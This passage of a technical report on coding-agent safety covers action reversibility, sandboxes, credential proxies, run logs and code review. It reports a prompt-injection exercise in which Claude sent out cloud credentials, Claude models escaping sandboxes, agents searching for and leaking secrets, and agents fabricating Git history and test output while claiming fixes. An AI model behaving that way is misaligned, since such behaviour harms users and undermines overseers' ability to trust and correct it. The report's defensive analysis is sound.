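*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule with a system that makes an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and queues its outgoing messages. At the end of the task, the system checks the changes and messages together, then either releases them all or discards them all. It cannot roll back a message after releasing it. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step looks reasonable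 on its own, and only checking them together shows that the message may contain something derived from the secret. In the researchers' own tests, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any effect got out, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

A pull request holds back a code change in much the same way. Holding back an action is harder when the agent needs a response. An agent that needs a quote from a supplier, for example, has to send its question before it can finish the task. Most agent software offers little help once the message is sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that effects in the outside world often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them. The survey found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

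### Hard cases

An edit to a private file is among the easiest actions to undo. All three conditions hold if the agent saved a copy first and has permission to write to the file, and if nobody else has used the new version. If a colleague has since edited the file, restoring the old copy would erase those edits.

Dropping a database table that has a backup could fall almost anywhere on the scale, even when the agent's command is the same. If the backup is complete and the agent has permission to restore it, the table may be fully restorable. If the backup ran at midnight and the agent deleted the table at noon, the backup is missing twelve hours of orders. If only an administrator can restore the table, the deletion seems to be R3 under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions. And if customers saw error messages in the meantime and bought elsewhere, restoring the table does not bring back those sales.

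Researchers disagree most plainly about a sent e-mail. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper about agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise treats a mistaken notification as compensable by a cancellation message. Anthropic uses an e-mail to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi place any intended delivery of content to outsiders at R4. The contents probably matter more than the fact of sending. If the e-mail gave the wrong time for a meeting, a correction that arrives the day before repairs nearly everything, but a correction repairs nothing if the e-mail contained the customer list. R4 also includes a misdirected greeting, so the label doesn't measure harm.

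Deleting a public post keeps new readers from seeing it but does not affect people who have already seen it. The delete button makes this easy to forget. *Task-State Governance* recommends that an interface offering rollback clearly mark the effects it cannot reverse, so that people do not assume everything has been undone.

A published software package creates a similar problem, although its recipients are often computers. The publisher may be able to withdraw a faulty version and release a corrected one, which helps people who have not yet installed the package and those who update it, but computers that already have the faulty version can keep running it. Publication therefore belongs at R4 under Waghmare and Sufi's rule about disclosure, even when a good correction follows within an hour.

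Leaking a key, the secret string that lets a program use an online service, is still rated R4 even though the owner can cancel the key and issue another. The leak is a disclosure, and under Waghmare and Sufi's rules the most serious effect sets the level. Cancelling the key prevents further access with it, but anyone who has already used it keeps whatever they copied. If the service's logs show that nobody used the key before it was cancelled, the only harm is probably the work of replacing it.

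## What does a sandbox prevent, and what still gets out?

A leak can't be undone, so it is safer to run an agent in a sandbox that doesn't contain the key or that blocks the agent from sending it anywhere. This protection works whatever the agent is trying to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An automated reviewer would have had little reason to object, since the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections work in such a case, though it does not report repeating the exercise with those limits in place.

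### How the limits work

A command that a developer runs on a laptop can normally open any file the developer can. It does this through the operating system, the software that controls the machine's files and hardware. A sandbox gives the operating system stricter rules for the agent's commands. Suppose the agent in the discount-code example runs the tests, and one of them tries to write a file. The operating system checks the file's location against the rules and returns an error if the location is off limits, however harmless the command looked.

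According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the project folder, but they can read almost the whole computer. That may include stored passwords, unless the rules block the folder that holds them. The network limit is therefore important for stopping a command from sending out what it reads. The sandbox routes a command's connections through a proxy, a program that passes requests on to the internet. The proxy checks the name of each destination against an allowlist, a list of permitted sites, and Claude Code prompts the user about any site not on it. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so a command inside cannot simply switch it off.

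The two limits also protect each other. Without the network limit, an agent could send away the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. Without the file limit, it could alter parts of the system to regain network access.

In a sandbox, the operating system applies both limits to a command and to its child processes, the programs that the command starts. A test command may start a dozen, and installing a package may run a script that nobody on the team has read. Without a sandbox, someone who approves "run the tests" sees one line of text and lets all of these programs run with the developer's full permissions. Isolation can still fail, and Anthropic has seen Claude models get out of a sandbox to complete a task.

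The sandbox may also not be running. If it cannot start, for example because the computer lacks required software, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without a sandbox. Organisations that depend on the sandbox can change this setting so that the commands fail instead.

### A laptop, a container and a cloud machine

Sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they enclose. The simplest kind covers only the shell, the program through which the agent runs commands. A container gives programs their own files and network settings, but shares the core of the operating system with the computer it runs on. A virtual machine is the strongest of the three because it has its own operating system. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* and its documentation for cloud sessions. Hooks are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session.

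| Environment | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed shell on a laptop | Commands the agent runs, and their child processes | Claude Code's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages; MCP servers; hooks |
| Container on a laptop | The whole Claude Code program, with its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers | Remote services; the laptop's own copy of the project, if the container shares that folder |
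| Cloud machine run by Anthropic | A separate operating system with a fresh copy of the repository | GitHub operations, remote connectors and the connection to the model, which all take separate routes |

The gaps in the first row are easy to overlook. If the shop's developer has connected an MCP server for the shop's email service, the agent could email every customer even though its shell has no network access. Anthropic says the sandboxed shell is not enough on its own for fully unattended work.

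Running a whole agent inside a sandbox also has drawbacks. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. MCP servers inside it also could not work with local programs such as databases. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop and the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It considers the reduction in security from moving the loop minimal.

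The virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from monitoring what Cowork was doing inside it. Administrators now retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

### Credentials the agent can use but not read

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has. The surest way to protect a credential is therefore to keep it out of that environment. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's real GitHub token off the agent's machine, so nothing running there can copy it. The Git program on the machine holds only a limited credential. When the agent pushes its work (uploads it to the shared repository), the request goes to a proxy outside the machine, which checks the limited credential, replaces it with the real token and forwards the request.

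A proxy in this position can also refuse requests. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes an earlier rule under which the proxy accepted pushes only to the session's current branch. The agent could update its own proposal but not the main version, even if the user's account had permission to do both. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule, so the proxy still rejects branch deletions but no longer limits which branches the agent can update. Teams that want such a limit have to set it on GitHub. Otherwise, an agent working for someone with write access could push straight to the main version without a pull request. Microsoft describes GitHub's Copilot agent as still having such a limit built in.

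Anthropic uses a similar method for other services. A user can store a "network secret", such as an API key, and a proxy adds it to requests after they leave the machine. OpenAI is stricter in the cloud version of Codex, which makes secrets available while setup scripts install software and removes them before the agent starts work.

An agent cannot leak a key that it never sees, but it can still misuse the key. If the key belongs to the shop's e-mail service, the agent can e-mail every customer. Storing a network secret also allows connections to the sites where the secret is used, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them.

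### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic does not explain how it measured the 84% fall in permission prompts or say whether harmful actions became more or less common.

Fewer prompts do not necessarily mean that the sandbox contains the agent better. An administrator who put every website on the allowlist would reduce the prompts further but weaken the sandbox. Some of the prompts that were removed also concerned damage that the sandbox does not prevent. In the sandbox's automatic mode, a command can rewrite files in the project folder without a prompt, even if the user normally approves each edit. Claude Code still prompts the user before a command deletes the home folder or another critical location.

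In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox contained about 93% of Codex's actions. Anthropic's figure is a reduction in prompts, not a share of actions, so comparing the two does not show which sandbox contains more.

### Routes that stay open

An agent can often upload to a site that it is allowed to download from. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own servers, because the agent cannot work without them. Someone outside the company then reported that a file containing hidden instructions and a key to another person's account could make Claude upload the user's files to that account. The proxy would allow the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the machine's own session token. It now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the site offers. For instance, an entry for GitHub lets an agent download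 a library but may also let it publish the shop's code in somebody else's repository. Claude Code's built-in proxy would allow both, since it checks the name of the site and does not read encrypted traffic.

An agent whose network access is switched off still connects to its model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers. The agent sends the files it reads to those servers with or without a sandbox. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that data may leave an otherwise offline machine this way.

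The project folder is also exposed, because the agent cannot do its job without changing it. Some of these changes take effect later, outside the sandbox. If the agent alters the script that builds the shop's website, the developer may run that script the next morning on a laptop, without any restrictions. Vendors protect a few of the most sensitive places. Codex cannot write to the folder that holds a repository's Git history, and Cowork can let its agent edit the files in a folder but not delete them. Anthropic advises that after an unattended run, users review whatever the agent could have changed.

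Connected services act with their own permissions, which can be much broader than the agent's. Claude Code can watch a pull request and reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account, labelling the replies as written by the agent. In some repositories, a comment on a pull request starts an automatic process that changes live infrastructure, so one of these replies could trigger a deployment. Anthropic suggests turning the feature off in such repositories. Codex always asks for approval before calling a connected tool that is labelled as destructive, but this safeguard depends on the tool's developer having labelled it correctly.

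### Current defaults

Codex works offline by default, and its web search normally returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting live sites. Users of the cloud version can turn on network access, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives them a preset list of sites for downloading software, including GitHub and GitLab, where people also publish code. Another setting allows only requests meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send out a little data in the address of a page it requests.

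Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall that by default allows access to package registries (sites where developers download packages) and some other sources of software. GitHub notes that the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from its shell, not MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. These warnings don't show reviewers any data sent to permitted sites.

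Google's *FAQ* for Jules says that the agent's virtual machines have internet access, and tells users to keep keys and passwords out of their repositories. Google is closing Jules, which will become read-only on 11 November 2027, according to the Ukrainian news report *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску* (24 Канал, 2026). Mistral, a French AI company, also gives its cloud sandbox outbound internet access so that the agent can install packages, read documentation and use other companies' services.

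Even a vendor whose sandbox is closed by default makes exceptions for its own staff. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its developers use Codex with a list of approved sites and have unfamiliar ones reviewed. But the company also lets the agent run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval, including commands that inspect its server clusters. These commands only read information, but engineers need it to find faults, and a fully closed sandbox would keep the agent from getting it.

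### One task under three settings

The discount-code task shows how each permission that makes an agent more useful also lets it affect something beyond the sandbox.

Suppose first that the agent has no network access. It works on a cloud machine with a copy of the shop's code and the packages that a setup script installed. It can find the checkout file, edit the date comparison and run most of the tests. If it deletes the whole project by mistake, the developer discards the machine and starts again. But one test needs a package that the setup script did not install. The agent cannot fetch it, so it has to hand over a partly tested change or wait for the developer to add the package. Only the proposed change and the text sent to the model leave the machine, and the change may still contain the time-zone error.

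With access to a package registry, the agent can install the missing package, run the test and fix what it finds. But code written by strangers then runs alongside the shop's own code and can read whatever the agent's commands can read. The agent might also choose the wrong package, perhaps one with a similar name, and add it to the shop's list of required packages. If a reviewer misses this, the package will reach every developer who installs the project and, after deployment, the machines that serve customers. Discarding the agent's machine will not remove the package from these other machines.

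Finally, the developer adds a password for the staging database, which belongs to a test version of the shop shared by the whole team. The agent can now check how the shop stores discount codes, and it finds that expiry times are in universal time, whereas promotions end at midnight in the shop's local time. It can therefore avoid the time-zone error that a reviewer had to catch under the first two settings.

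The same password lets the agent change data that other people are using. If the tests begin by emptying the database, the whole team loses its test data, and discarding the agent's machine does not bring it back. If the database contains copies of real orders, customers' names and addresses can enter the text sent to the model, and the agent might copy some of them into a test file and push it to GitHub. A test order might also trigger an e-mail to a real customer if the rehearsal shop can send e-mail.

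Giving the agent a read-only database account would remove some of these risks. The agent could still learn about the time zones but could not empty the database. Anthropic says more generally that companies can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to a live system. But a read-only account would not keep customers' details out of the model's context. The team also has to know what each credential gives access to and whether the agent could find others, because the agent in the PocketOS deletion used a stray token. Hiding the staging password behind a proxy would stop it from leaking, but the agent could still use it to empty the database. The developer would not see the deletion in the diff, which would show only three changed lines of checkout code.

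## What happens during a run that the final diff never shows?

If an agent empties a staging database, the diff won't show it, because a diff compares only two saved versions of a project's files. Git stores each version as a commit, a snapshot of the files. The diff in a pull request compares the main version with the agent's latest commit and omits what the agent did in between.

Even inside the project folder, Git covers only some of the files. Git's manual defines tracked files as those that were in the last snapshot or that someone has marked for the next one. All other files are untracked. Teams usually leave downloaded packages and password files untracked on purpose, so if an agent overwrites the developer's local password file, the diff won't show the change.

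A diff also misses anything the agent does and then reverses. Suppose the agent edits a settings file to switch off the login check on a test server, then switches it back on five minutes later. If it makes no commit in between, the two snapshots match, although anyone could have entered the server in the meantime.

### What remains if the team rejects the pull request

Rejecting a pull request discards the proposed change but does not undo what the agent did while preparing it. Whether an effect remains depends mainly on where it happened. When a vendor discards a cloud machine, the effects inside it disappear too, whether or not the team accepts the code. Effects on a laptop or a shared service remain until somebody corrects them.

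| Effect during the run | Example at the online shop | What remains after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Files created and removed | The agent deletes an untracked settings file | On a laptop, the file stays deleted; on a discarded machine, nothing remains |
| Install scripts | A package's script changes which programs start with the computer | On a laptop, the change stays; anything the script sent out stays sent |
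| Network requests | The agent uploads an error report containing customers' names | The recipient keeps the report |
| Database migrations (changes to a database's structure) | The agent removes a column from the staging database | The column stays missing |
| Cloud resources | The agent rents a server for its tests | The server keeps running and costing money |
| Stopped processes | The agent stops the program that sends order confirmations | The program stays off until someone restarts it |
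| Secrets read | The agent prints a password file while looking for a setting | The password stays in the run record, and the model's provider has received it |
| Messages sent | The agent e-mails a customer | The customer still has the e-mail |

Many effects that the diff doesn't show need no correction, such as the downloads and temporary files that nearly every run produces. A database migration is easy to misread because the diff shows the script that would remove a column, and a reviewer who rejects the script may well assume that nobody has run it. If the agent has already tried it on the staging database, the team's existing code now refers to a column that no longer exists.

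An install script's actions may not even appear in the record of the agent's tool calls. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a package whose script sends out credentials during installation. The agent's log may contain only the install command and a success message. Someone would have to check the logs of the server that received the credentials to find out that they had been sent.

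### 547 reported failures

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for damage that coding agents had done during ordinary work, without an attacker. They started with 16,586 GitHub issues (public problem reports) from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which reduced the set to 789. Three people reviewed those and confirmed 547.

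The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical severity. They found data loss in 170 and a security breach in 101, and a single failure could count as both.

These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents cause serious harm, because people open an issue when something has gone wrong and rarely report an uneventful session. The study also doesn't separate effects that a diff would show from those it would miss. Its cases include an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which any reviewer would notice and Git could restore if the developer had committed them. The reports also leave out damage that nobody noticed, which is probably more likely to be missing from the diff.

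Some of the reports describe harm that a code review could not have found. One developer asked Claude Code to find out why part of a web service was refusing requests. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, took real secrets from a settings file and put them into a request, and they ended up in an outside service's logs. The eventual fix might be an ordinary diff of a few lines. Even if the developer rejected it, the secrets would still be in those logs and would have to be replaced.

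Another report shows how long such an effect can go unnoticed. A developer asked Claude Code to set up resources on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a development dataset of only 35 megabytes. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It chose a business-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated several other services and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a bill of about $2,400 for resources that should have cost roughly $30.

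At that price, the database accounts for $2,250 of the bill. The agent had set up what the developer asked for, so no failing test would have revealed the mistake. A reviewer could have caught it in a diff only if the agent had written its choice of database to a file that Git tracked.

### How persistence and caution can cause harm

Issue reports rarely include a full record of the run, so they give little information about how the agent came to do the damage. Feng and colleagues could observe this directly because they built 212 tasks, each with a danger planted in it, and ran coding agents on them in containers. After each run, a program checked for one specified kind of harm in the files, databases and logs of the services the agent had contacted. Harm counted even if the agent repaired it before finishing.

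Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, caused harm on 20.9% of the tasks whose harmless versions it could reliably complete. A task counted toward that figure if any of four attempts caused harm. Every task contained a trap and the researchers had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, so the figure is not a rate for everyday work, and the transcripts are more useful here.

In one test, Codex was running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with approvals off. Codex instructs its model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". The user asked it to finish some code, let people download internal support files without logging in, and publish the release. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customers' data and that it should perhaps pause. It then cited the approval setting and the instruction to work autonomously, concluded that asking for confirmation "isn't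 really an option", and published the release.

The user had asked for the change, so the agent did not exceed its instructions. But the model treated the approval setting as a reason not to raise a serious concern. A later diff would show that one word had changed in a settings file, but by then the release was already out. In another attempt at the same task, the model stopped because it took the instruction to be about finishing work, not about overriding its judgement on safety.

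Two transcripts are too few to show how often this happens, and the overall results are mixed. The model GLM-5.3 caused harm on 77.0% of tasks in Codex and 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent, a simpler program that gives no such instruction. Qwen3.7-Max caused harm slightly less often in Codex (73.2%) than in Mini-SWE-agent (78.4%). The two programs differ in their tools and settings too, so the instruction may explain only part of any gap.

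An agent's precautions can do damage too. In another task, an agent had to rename ten data files, and its instructions referred to a ready-made program for the job. The agent found text in the program suggesting that it would create junk files, so it copied the data into a temporary folder, which it called a sandbox, and ran the program there.

But running a program in a folder does not limit where it can write. The program put ten junk files in the real project folder, while the agent checked only the copies and concluded that nothing had happened. The agent then refused to use the program on the real data and renamed the files correctly itself. If it had committed only the renamed files, the diff would have shown no problem, and the junk files would have stayed in the project folder, untracked. An agent running Qwen3.8-Max tested the same program more carefully. It used an operating-system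 command that made the temporary folder look like the whole disk to the program, so the junk files landed inside that folder.

### What makes a run record good evidence

To find such effects afterwards, a team needs a record of the whole run. It should cover the agent's tool calls and their results, as well as the machine's setup, when install scripts often run. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) announced that Copilot's session logs would include the output of a team's own setup steps. Until then, users had to look for that output in a longer, separate log.

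Even a complete list of tool calls doesn't show what a program did silently, so the team also needs records from the systems the agent reached. Those records can be incomplete too. For example, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, Azure by default records when someone creates, changes or deletes a cloud resource, but usually not when someone reads one. Fetching a secret from Azure's password store appears only in a separate log that customers have to switch on.

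The record should also be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Claude Code keeps its transcripts as unencrypted text on the user's computer, and Anthropic notes that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. A command that runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions could delete them, perhaps while clearing disk space. Users can also delete the transcripts or stop Claude Code from writing them. Anthropic warns that deleting a cloud session permanently removes its event data.

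Other records are harder to lose. Nobody can change or delete entries in Azure's activity log. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says users can archive the Copilot cloud agent's sessions but not delete them, although they can delete sessions from their own computers. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feature, introduced in July, that lets some large customers stream prompts, responses and tool calls to a log store of their choice as the agent works.

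Since March 2026, each commit by Copilot's cloud agent has included a link to the full logs of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Someone reviewing the code, or investigating it later, can follow the link to see why the agent made the change.

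The link doesn't help someone who starts from an unexplained server or a customer's complaint, because they have no commit to follow. If the agent used the developer's account, the cloud provider's log will show the developer's name and may not show that an agent was involved. Giving the agent its own account would make the two records much easier to match.

The record also has to last until someone needs it. The retention periods in the table are defaults from Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. The one for Copilot's cloud sessions comes from *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, by a Microsoft employee, jorgebalderas (2025).

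| Record | What it covers | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts on the user's computer | Everything that passes through the agent's tools | 30 days |
| Azure activity log | Creation, changes and deletion of cloud resources | 90 days |
| GitHub audit log | Changes to Copilot's settings and licences, and agents' activity on GitHub's website | 180 days |
| Copilot cloud agent's session logs | The agent's reasoning and tool use | The life of the account |

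With these defaults, the developer in the Azure case would have lost the transcript about five months before the bill arrived. Azure would have deleted the activity log entry for the database's creation about three months before the bill. That log is the only place Azure records who created a resource. Customers can keep entries longer only if they arrange it before the 90 days run out.

Keeping logs for years can also expose secrets. If an agent prints a password, Claude Code writes it to the transcript, and Anthropic suggests shorter retention as one way to limit the exposure. Anyone with access to the repository can view Copilot's cloud sessions by default, so a secret in the log could reach everyone on the project. But deleting logs sooner also removes evidence of what happened during a run.

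### Checking an agent's account against the record

An agent usually ends a run by writing a summary of what it did. The summary is part of the run record, but the model generates it, so it can contain errors that the recorded result of a command cannot.

In one report that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, a developer asked Claude Code to patch a live web service and told it to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the change and that the diff was clean, but the change was still there. The diff was good evidence here because the disputed change was in a tracked file, so the developer could check the diff directly instead of relying on the agent's description.

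Other false reports are harder to spot because they look like evidence. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that broke a data-loading feature and then invented a Git history to explain the crash. They found 86 reports in which an agent made an unsupported claim about its work and 53 in which it also forged supporting evidence, such as test output. They call these deception and fabrication, but make no claim about the agent's intent.

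A reader of the run record can check the agent's claims by looking for the tool calls that would support them. If the agent says it restored a file, the record should contain a command or edit that did so, followed by a result showing the file's contents. If it says the tests passed, the program around the model should have recorded their output. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that products link claims to this evidence automatically and not report success without it.

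A team can use a good record to find out what it has to correct, such as which customers received a mistaken e-mail or which password needs replacing. But the record rarely contains what the team would need to put things back. For instance, the log of a command that emptied a table contains the command but usually none of the rows. A record is also more useful when someone reads it early. If the developer in the Azure case had checked the activity log after a week, the database would have cost about $90. After six months, even a perfect log could have helped the developer understand the bill but not reduce it.

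## What does reviewing a pull request catch?

The case for reviewing finished work is that one decision with the full context should be better than hundreds without it. Review catches defects in the code itself only if somebody reads the change and the diff contains enough information to judge it.

### How the merge gate works

A team can require review by protecting its main branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a protection rule can block a merge until a set number of people with write access have approved the pull request and certain automated checks, usually the project's tests, have passed. A skipped check counts as a pass.

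An approval covers the code as the reviewer read it, and an agent might add commits afterwards. GitHub can cancel approvals when the diff changes, but teams have to switch this on. GitLab, which calls pull requests "merge requests", cancels approvals by default in this case, according to its *Merge request approval settings*. GitHub's protection rules also exempt administrators by default, so an agent using an administrator's account may be able to merge without review.

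GitHub and GitLab both try to stop people from approving work they gave to an agent. GitHub does not count the requester's approval of Copilot's work, so a repository that requires approvals needs another reviewer, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitLab treats prompting an AI system to write code as writing it, according to its *Composite identity*, so it names the person who started the agent as the author. Authors cannot approve their own merge requests by default, but they can change the approval rules on an individual merge request unless the team has locked those rules. These restrictions do little for a developer working alone, who usually requires no approvals and can merge an agent's change without anyone else reviewing it.

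The second reviewer can now be a model. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that counts Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a pull request needs. It is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent.

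Cursor offers an agent that approves pull requests below a risk level chosen by the team. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent does not apply looser approval rules to the pull request that introduces them. The agent can wait for Cursor's other AI reviewers, and it withholds approval if they take longer than about eight minutes. But if one of them never started on the latest commit, the agent decides without it.

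### What people find in a diff

Reviewers object to many changes that pass the tests. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, cite a study by the evaluation group METR of AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks. Maintainers, the people who look after a project, would have declined to merge roughly half of them. The rejected patches may not all have had bugs, because maintainers also turn down code that is hard to read or does not suit the project.

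Reviewers can catch some faults only if they know where the code will run. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Alamofire, a networking library for the programming language Swift. The change included a condition that left out some code on older iPhones and iPads. A reviewer pointed out that the code also had to be left out on Linux and Windows, or the library might not build there.

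Reviewers also miss things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 739 comments by human reviewers on 240 pull requests and identified a specific improvement to the code in 447 of the comments. When ChatGPT reviewed the same changes, it raised many issues that the human reviewers had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful.

Larger diffs make review harder. Earlier research collected by Goel and colleagues found that reviewers prefer small, focused changes, that larger ones take longer to review, and that size predicts defects. One analysis summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that larger pull requests were less likely to be merged for every AI agent it examined. The lower merge rate doesn't show how many more defects reviewers miss in a large diff, since a reviewer may reject one because it is too long to check.

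### Who reviews agents' pull requests

As of the end of October 2026, 21% of the public GitHub pull requests sampled by *Agent Trends*, an online tracker, carried an agent's mark. The true share is probably higher, since unmarked pull requests can also contain agents' code. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

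Better data come from two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, whose records cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Cross's *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (2026), a news article about their paper, reports that review time rose by 49% at firms using coding agents and that formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%. Reviewers at these firms were evidently still raising objections, though perhaps because the code had more problems.

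Public repositories show who reviews pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), and also compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
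|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The first column shows that people reviewed fewer than one in six of the agents' pull requests. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, though, people reviewed the agents' work about as often as each other's. So much of the lack of review seems to come from projects where review is rare anyway.

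In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "thanks" as human review, so a comment doesn't prove that anyone read the code closely.

A comment posted from a person's account may have been written by an AI. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in the crewAI project, a maintainer's account had posted a review written by AI agents on 220 of 283 agent pull requests. On 162 of those 220, that review was the only comment from anyone but the pull request's author.

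The high rate of unreviewed merges may have been temporary. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed the full pull-request histories of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's work. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, and more if not.

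Acceptance rates are also weaker evidence of defects than they seem. In the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* covers, teams merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. The difference arose at approval. Once someone other than the author had approved a pull request, teams merged it about 95% of the time, whether an agent or a person had written it. Without that approval, they merged 61% of people's pull requests but only 12% of agents'. Reviewers sometimes turn down agents' work for reasons other than its content. In crewAI, a deletion of code stalled when a bot account proposed it but was merged when a person proposed the same change.

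### Has fatigue moved from prompts to reviews?

A developer running several agents may soon have a queue of pull requests to review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth, except in the case of waiting time, where it compares the first half with the second.

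| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on, and they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving. A reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, though the two are hard to separate because every reviewer gains experience over time. Reviewers who assign the agents' tasks may also have learned which tasks agents do well.

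*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up using the same collection of pull requests, found that the association with experience also holds after controlling for the size of the change. It reports that the typical comment was only 11 words long, so comment length is a crude measure of attention.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that they found the opposite trend, with a growing share of agents' merged work receiving human review. Both findings could be true if teams now review more pull requests but review each one less closely. None of the researchers planted a known defect in a pull request, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts, so these studies cannot show what share of defects reviewers miss or whether that share is rising.

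Reviewers appear to approve less automatically than people answering prompts. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, the people Yu and colleagues followed approved 42% of the time, while users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts. But many of the other reviews were comments without a decision, an option that people answering prompts don't have.

More AI review may not relieve the pressure on reviewers. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up with the volume (Murphy-Hill, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). Reviewers also had to deal with larger pull requests and with developers who took too little responsibility for what their tools had written. The developers surveyed said the most useful remedies included more support for reviewers and doing some of the checking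 before a pull request reaches them.

### What AI reviewers find

Using models as reviewers, Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer finds more when given the run record as well as the diff. Three combinations of model and coding program each attempted the same 113 programming tasks from DeepSWE, producing 339 implementations. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each implementation with the task's reference solution, which the agents never saw, and wrote the comments a good reviewer might make, 882 in total.

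GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every implementation in two programs, Codex and GitHub's Copilot, without seeing the reference solution or the comments. This gave six combinations of coding agent and reviewing program. The table shows recall, the share of the reference comments that the reviewer also made, averaged across the six combinations.

| What the reviewer had besides the diff and the repository | Recall |
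|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% |
| The whole run record | 25.87% |
| The whole record, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.08% |
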